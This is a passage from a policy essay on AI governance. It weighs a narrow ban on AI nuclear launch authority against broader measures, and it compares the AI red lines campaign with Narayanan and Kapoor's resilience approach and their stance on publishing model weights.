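Still, the treaty suggests how a narrow ban could end a broader effort. Fallout frightened the public more than any other part of nuclear testing, and the treaty removed most of it while the arms race continued out of sight. People can easily imagine and fear a machine that fires missiles by itself, but not an analyst's chatbot that misreads a cargo list, so a launch ban might remove the public's main worry and leave most of the danger. Politicians might accept that outcome. According to Sagan's abstract, leaders need to be seen acting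 after a disaster, and a visible measure can meet that need whether or not it works.

There is little evidence from AI on whether adopting one safeguard reduces support for others. After Biden and Xi promised in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, their governments went on to a wider dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, so the promise evidently did not stop further talks. But better relations between the two countries could explain the promise, the dialogue and the channel. A survey could cheaply test part of the worry by telling half the respondents that governments had banned AI from launching nuclear weapons, then asking everyone how much they wanted rules on AI in early-warning systems.

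Narayanan and Kapoor fear the opposite, that early restrictions will lead to too many later ones. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that limits on who can obtain powerful AI would gain only a few months, because rivals soon catch up. To keep the limits working, governments would then have to control published models, and eventually research. But court rulings and executive action undid the restrictions in a historical example they give, in which the US government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some.

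People who want a first measure to lead to others can write the next step into the agreement. A launch ban could include a date for talks on early warning and require each government to report on its warning systems before then. The 1963 preamble shows that a stated goal is not enough, but a deadline would at least make it obvious when governments had missed it.

### Red lines or resilience?

The red lines campaign and Narayanan and Kapoor give very different advice about how to spend a limited budget of political attention.

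The campaign wants governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. More than 300 prominent people support it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The organisers leave the exact list to scientists and diplomats, but their examples include giving AI nuclear launch authority, letting it copy itself without permission, and deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. They call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree".

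The main attraction of this approach is that rivals can agree on a rule that requires them to give up little, but a weakness is that such a rule may also change little. Agreement has been slow even on such rules. Governments have still made no formal commitment against AI launch, which is probably the easiest of the examples.

The plan is also more complex than its short list suggests, because people would have to build several institutions to enforce it, as they would for a halt. The organisers want auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it, as well as national regulators who would license advanced systems and punish violations.

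Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually and stay under human control, much as electricity did. They prefer resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. They consider limits on who can have powerful AI "brittle" because these rely on "a single chokepoint". If someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, the limits fail everywhere at once. Such limits also draw attention away from defences closer to the harm.

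Fraudulent email is their clearest example. A model asked to write a persuasive message can't distinguish a salesman from a thief, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, they want better checks on people who order synthetic DNA and dangerous materials.

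A government can usually start small on resilience and still benefit. But many agencies, companies and local institutions must each make time for it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, and that a ban on a few companies looks attractive partly because the president can impose one alone. If they are right about both, resilience may be the better plan in theory but harder to carry out than a ban.

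Their premise is open to challenge, since someone who expects AI to surpass people soon will doubt that spam filters and hospital repairs can contain it. But *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, rejects the premise and still finds that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that defenders need strong AI even more if attackers' AI is improving quickly.

The two programmes conflict less than their language suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay, and their objection to limits on access doesn't apply to a launch ban, which restricts what a few governments do with AI without limiting anyone else's access. They divide their own proposals into four groups and think that three of the groups would help however AI develops. These three include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.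 A supporter of red lines could accept all three groups, and would need some of these measures to find out whether anyone had crossed a line.

The main disagreement is over the fourth group, which includes publishing the weights of powerful models so that defenders everywhere can use them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course if AI developed differently than they expect. That is good advice for most policies, but no government can get back every copy of a model's weights once people have downloaded them.
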